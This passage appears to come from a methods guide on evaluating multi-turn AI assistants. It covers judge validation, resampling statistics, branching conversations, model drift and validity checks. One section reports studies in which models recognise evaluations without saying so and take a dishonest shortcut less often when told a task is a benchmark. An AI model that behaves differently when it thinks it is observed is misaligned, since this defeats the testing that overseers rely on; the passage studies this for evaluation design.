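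### When people disagree about what is considerate

Careful raters can disagree because they have different standards. In one of Kumar and colleagues' conversations, a supporter says, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive, but some crowdworkers thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding.

The experts' ratings aren't necessarily the right standard. On questions such as whether a reply would make someone feel understood, crowdworkers agreed more closely than experts did with the people who had sought support (median κ 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have given high ratings out of politeness.

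Cultures and individuals may also differ over whether blunt correction is considerate. If a rubric's only criterion is whether the assistant was considerate, the judge has to apply its own standard. It is better to ask the judge about something observable, such as whether the assistant mentioned the news about the strike before cancelling anything, and to ask the user whether it did so considerately. If the user isn't available, the judge can use preferences she stated in advance.

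When the tester needs one rubric for many people, each group should have its own raters and results. Suppose 70% of raters like direct corrections and 30% find them rude. A judge that agrees with the first group 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time agrees with raters 75% of the time overall, which hides its low agreement with the minority. In simulations, Omar, Dror and colleagues (*AltRA-Test*, 2026) found that a judge could pass their test by following the larger group's views. They suggest testing the judge separately within each group. If the groups rank the assistants differently, the tester should report both rankings instead of averaging them.

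### Checking a judge against people

The tester should first set aside about 100 conversations that cover every model in the test and include many failures. At least three people then score each conversation independently, without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. If their chance-corrected agreement is below about 0.2, the rubric probably needs rewriting, because the scorers agree too little for a judge to match them.

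Next, the tester checks whether the judge could stand in for one of these people. In Omar and colleagues' method, the tester repeatedly draws a sample of conversations with three human scores each, replaces one of the three with the judge's score, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the judge passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably less than 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. Disagreement with the judge included must then stay below 0.44, which means agreement must stay above 0.56.

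If the same few people score everything, the tester can instead use the method from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). The method leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the LLM judge matches the remaining people about as well as that person does. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, and only 71 of the 201 judge-dataset combinations passed with the standard prompt. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among three people was 0.90, but replacing one of them with even the best judge lowered it to 0.61. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge, 95 combinations passed. A tester who tries several prompts should choose one on a first set of conversations and run the final check on a different set.

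A judge that passes the check may still be biased towards particular models, so the tester should compare its average score with people's separately for each assistant. The check is also worth repeating if the judge model changes or if developers have trained one of the assistants on the judge's scores.

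## Working out how much the results can be relied on

If a tester ran the test again with other tasks, another simulated user or another judge, the scores would differ somewhat. Before concluding that one model is better than another, the tester needs to know how much the scores are likely to vary between such runs.

### Why 1,000 turns can be worth 149

Suppose two models each have 50 conversations of 20 turns, and a judge marks every turn as good or bad. One model gets 60% of its turns right and the other 70%. If the 1,000 turns per model were independent, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a chance error in it) would be

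√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

The 10-point gap would then be 4.7 standard errors, well above the threshold of about 2 that researchers usually apply.

But turns in the same conversation are not independent. An assistant that takes "the late one" to mean the wrong train in turn 2 will probably still have the wrong train in turn 3, and some users are harder to understand from start to finish. A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the number of independent turns that would be equally informative:

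effective turns = total turns ÷ (1 + ρ × (*n* − 1)).

Here *n* is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between two turns of the same conversation. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 turns give as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 0.3 × 19), or about 149, independent turns. The standard error rises to 5.5 points, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the two models could be equally good.

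| Conversations per model | Turns in each | Effective turns | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 149 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 40 | 157 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 299 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 455 | 3.2 |

Doubling the number of conversations makes the results much more reliable, but doubling their length barely helps. Splitting the same 1,000 turns into 200 short conversations helps even more. However, a tester who cares about late changes still needs long conversations, because a five-turn conversation can't show that a model forgets in turn 12 which train the user wants. The tester can still score fewer turns. Scoring five turns spread over each of the 50 long conversations is worth about 114 independent turns, which gives three-quarters of the information with a quarter of the scoring.

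Giving both models the same tasks also helps, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and so affects the gap between them less. If the two models' average scores on the same task correlate at 0.5, the gap in the original design rises from 1.8 to 2.6 standard errors with the same number of conversations.

All these figures assume that any two turns in a conversation are equally correlated. If the correlation is instead 0.3 between neighbouring turns and fades with distance, the 1,000 turns give as much information as about 560 independent turns.

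### Resampling whole conversations

The tester doesn't have to guess how the correlation behaves. Resampling whole conversations, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap, takes it into account automatically. With two models that did the same 50 tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take both models' complete conversations for each task drawn, and calculate the gap between the models.
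3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval.

Resampling single turns rather than whole conversations would make the confidence interval too narrow, because it would break up the conversations. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) tested which text features were associated with manipulative replies and two other labels in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Treating every turn as independent produced 65 significant associations, but only 35 remained significant after Schessl resampled whole conversations. A correction based only on the correlation between neighbouring turns would have kept all 65, which suggests that lasting differences between conversations matter too.

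The 30 associations that dropped out may still be real, because the stricter test also misses more real effects. The size of the problem also varies between datasets. In three public dialogue collections, 0% to 5.3% of the associations dropped out, while in a set of counselling sessions the typical confidence interval became 1.7 times as wide.

One person supplied 79% of the turns in Schessl's main collection, so we may learn little about other people even from 202 separate conversations. When participants have several conversations each, the tester should resample people rather than conversations. The method also needs enough units to draw from, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, below which the intervals tend to be too narrow. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does the resampling and estimates how large a test needs to be.

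### Deciding what to sample more

Resampling shows how the result might change with other conversations of the same kind, but not with a different simulated user or judge if every conversation used the same ones. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests marked by people, can be used to estimate each source of variation separately and then predict the error of other designs.

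In the made-up example below, a model does 50 tasks once each, with one simulated user, one judge and one prompt wording. The judge scores each conversation from 0 to 100. To find how much a source of variation, such as the choice of tasks, adds to the error of the average score, the tester divides the variance from that source by the number of times it was sampled.

| Source | Variance | Number sampled | Contribution to error | Contribution with twice as many |
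|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner (simulated user) | 16 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Run (same task, repeated) | 600 | 50 | 12 | 6 |
| Judge | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Task | 400 | 50 | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt wording | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **46** | |

The standard error is √46, or 6.8 points. A tester who calculated it only from the spread of the 50 scores would include just the variation from tasks and runs, and would get √20, or 4.5 points.

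Simulated partners vary much less than tasks do, but they contribute the most to the error variance because the design has only one. Splitting the same 50 conversations between two simulated partners would cut the total variance to 38 for almost no extra money. Adding a second judge would lower it to 33.5, compared with 36 from doubling the number of tasks instead. With one simulated partner, one judge and one wording, adding tasks could not bring the standard error below √26, or 5.1 points.

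When comparing models, the tester needs to know whether a judge is stricter with one model than with the others. The tester can estimate this if each judge scores every model.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this method to a safety benchmark in which three models judged the replies of four others. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements about particular replies for 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

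Results on other tests vary for different reasons. Messing found that the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on a multiple-choice exam, which needs no judge. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of spoken conversations with AI agents, reports that results varied more between repeated runs of the same scenario than between different scenarios on all nine of its measures. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, small differences in *VitaBench* (2025) grew over several turns until the conversations diverged. The researchers chose four runs per task after comparing averages of different numbers of runs with the average of 32.

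A tester needs a pilot to find out how much of the variation in scores comes from the tasks, simulators, runs and judges. For example, the pilot could run 20 tasks twice with each of three simulators and have three judges score all 120 conversations. It will give only a rough idea of how much judges in general differ. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), simulated data with three judges gave an estimated variance in strictness of 0.08, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

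Kishore's example also shows that agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence of reliability. Five runs with the same judge and prompt agreed almost perfectly (0.93 out of 1), but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when the calculation allowed for other judges and prompts. Averaging four ratings from two judges with two prompts each raised it to 0.88, while averaging five from the same judge and prompt raised it only to 0.78. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. Kishore had built a preference for long answers into all three judges, and none of the reliability or agreement checks detected it.

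### Continuing one conversation in several ways

Testers often want to know how an earlier message affected the rest of a conversation. Comparing conversations with and without the message can mislead them, because the partner influences both whether the message appears and what happens afterwards. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll each talking to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll makes it worse. If the troll then expresses less faith in democracy, the chatbot's rudeness may not be the cause.

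Branching avoids this problem. The tester stops a conversation at one turn, makes copies, changes a single message in some of them and lets them all continue. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user means the 18:40 or the 21:10 in one set of copies, and guess in the other. If the tester continues each version 20 times, the user might get the right ticket 18 times after the question and 11 times after the guess. Everything before that message was identical, so the difference comes from the message or from chance.

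When researchers edit a conversation and rerun it, they also need to rerun the unedited version for comparison. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked out the model's earlier replies one at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements led to a better final score. But they tried about six replacements per conversation. If each had a 15% chance of improving the score by luck, about 62% of the conversations would improve at least once. Conversations chosen because they went badly also tend to score better when rerun, even when nothing is changed.

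Li and colleagues ran a control on 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, comparing each edited version with a fresh continuation of the unedited one. Editing still raised the score by 8.5 points out of 100, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4. But a single continuation is not enough to judge an edit. When they repeated 60 of the edits that had made the most difference, only 43 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs, even with randomness set to zero.

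Their user messages were recorded in advance, so the user couldn't react to the changed reply. This isolates the effect on the model but leaves out much of what matters for grounding, such as whether a user notices a wrong guess and corrects it. To include that, the tester has to let the user write new responses after the changed reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) split 518 conversations into two branches just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply. One branch kept the user's message and the other replaced it with a calmer one, and the study continued both to see whether any difference lasted.

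Twenty branches of one conversation are still evidence about only one conversation, so the tester should average the effect within each conversation and then resample conversations as before.

### Conversations that end early

Conversations end at different times because the user succeeds, gives up or runs into a technical fault, so the average score at each turn can cover a different set of conversations. Suppose 60 of 100 conversations score 0.8 on every turn and the other 40 score 0.4, for an average of 0.64. If half the users in the lower-scoring group give up after turn 5, the average from turn 6 onwards is 0.70, even though no conversation has improved. If satisfied users leave first, the model will seem to get worse.

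The tester can catch this by reporting how many conversations are left at each turn, and by comparing early and late turns only in conversations that reached the late turns.

Survival analysis can estimate how long a conversation lasts before something goes wrong, even when some conversations end early. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) used it to study when models abandon a correct answer over up to eight rounds of pressure, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used it for tasks of up to 20 steps. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations contain a misunderstanding in turn 1, another 40 end after that turn without one, and 10 of the remaining 50 contain their first misunderstanding in turn 2. The chance of getting through both turns without a misunderstanding is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Subtracting the 20 conversations with misunderstandings from the original 100 would give 80%,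 because this counts the 40 short conversations as if they had got through turn 2 without one.

The calculation assumes that the conversations that ended early were no more likely to go wrong than the others, which is false if people leave because they are annoyed. The tester should record why each conversation ended and count a frustrated exit as a failure. If the reasons are unknown, the tester can calculate the result twice, first as if all the missing turns had gone well and then as if they had all gone badly. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly suggests that tests of agents report how often a run makes a genuine attempt at the task separately from how well the genuine attempts do.

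### Models that change during the test

A model can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services through which developers use models. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, so testers who use an open model are protected from such changes only if they run it themselves.

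*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider changing how it delivers a model and replacing the model with another under the same name. Either can spoil a comparison. If a tester runs one assistant in March and another in May, and the simulated user or the judge changes in April, the effect of that change could be mistaken for a difference between the assistants.

Alternating between the assistants throughout the test is safer, because a change during the test then affects both about equally. The tester can also repeat a small fixed set of conversations at the beginning, middle and end. If the scores on these conversations shift by more than they normally vary between runs, the later results need to be treated separately. If the tester saves every transcript, one judge can score them all again.

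### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may not behave as it would with a real user. If it doesn't mention the test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.

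The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised its score substantially, and giving it a false objective lowered the score.

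A small experiment on a newer model found a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered a dishonest shortcut. Adding a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The two studies may be consistent, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" is also a clue to the objective. But peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task.

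For another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test seemed to influence a choice in 43% of its audit conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how the behaviour changed, so readers can't use the figure to adjust a score up or down.

A simulated user may reveal to the model that it is being tested. In *TRACER* (2026), people who saw a real user's conversation next to a simulated one could tell which was real more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but did no better than guessing when a specially trained simulator did. The study didn't test whether models notice the same differences.

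A model can also recognize a theory of mind test because the user is always mistaken about something. A tester can mix in conversations where the user is right about the strike and see whether the assistant corrects her anyway. The tester can also tell the model in some conversations that this is a test, and in others that the test is about noticing mistaken beliefs. If the score rises only when the model is told what the test is about, the model can notice mistaken beliefs but often doesn't, and any hint of the purpose in the ordinary version will make its score too high.

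### Whether the score measures the right property

A test can give precise scores and still measure the wrong thing. Testers can check for this by seeing whether different measures of the same property agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. These measures should also agree more than measures of different properties do, which is called discriminant validity. Suppose a tester measures grounding and theory of mind in 30 models and finds these correlations.

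| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Grounding in a picture game, and grounding as a judge rates it | 0.55 |
| Grounding in a picture game, and theory of mind as a judge rates it | 0.50 |
| Grounding and theory of mind, both as the same judge rates them | 0.80 |

The 0.55 is less encouraging than it looks by itself, because scores on the picture game agree almost as well with ratings of a different property, and the judge's two sets of ratings agree with each other most closely of all. The judge is probably giving each model one overall mark rather than rating the two properties separately.

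*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these checks to six personality traits of simulated users, measuring each trait in three ways. Two measures of the same trait had an average correlation of 0.73, and the correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 comparisons. A tester who checked only for agreement would therefore have accepted nearly all the measures. But only 68% of the comparisons also showed the two measures agreeing more closely with each other than with measures of other traits. The measures distinguished respectfulness from other traits much more reliably than they distinguished intellectual curiosity.

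*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the method to 56 benchmarks by checking whether models rank more similarly on benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Strong models tend to do well at everything, which makes rankings similar even on unrelated benchmarks, so it helps to include models of similar general ability that differ in the skill being measured. The comparison also needs a fair number of models, because with only nine, a correlation of 0.6 has a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Sometimes measures of the same property give opposite results, as when GPT-4o shows high trust in investment games but low trust in persuasion tests.

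The score should also predict what models do elsewhere. The tester writes down a prediction before collecting new data, for example that assistants that asked about "the late one" in the test will buy fewer wrong tickets for real customers. The new tasks and partners should differ from those in the test, or the prediction may succeed only because they share quirks. The tester can also compare the score with a general reasoning benchmark. If the benchmark predicts the wrong tickets equally well, the conversation test adds nothing for that purpose.

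### What to report

The entries on the right are made-up examples for the comparison of two models.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 50 tasks, the same for both models, with one 20-turn conversation per task |
| Result and its error | A gap of 10 points, 95% interval −1 to 21, from resampling whole conversations |
| Dependence between turns | An average correlation of 0.3 within conversations |
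| Partners, judges and wordings | Two simulators, two judges and three wordings, with the gap for each |
| Runs | The number per task, and how far repeated runs differed |
| Versions and dates | Exact names of the assistants, simulators and judges, with the dates of every run |
| Endings | 46 conversations reached turn 20, three users gave up (scored as failures) and one crashed (left out) |
| Test recognition | Scores with and without a line that reveals the purpose |
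| Validity | Correlations with another measure of the same property and with a measure of a different one |
| Prediction elsewhere | What the tester predicted in advance, and what happened |
| Materials | All prompts, scoring guides and transcripts, including those of failed runs |
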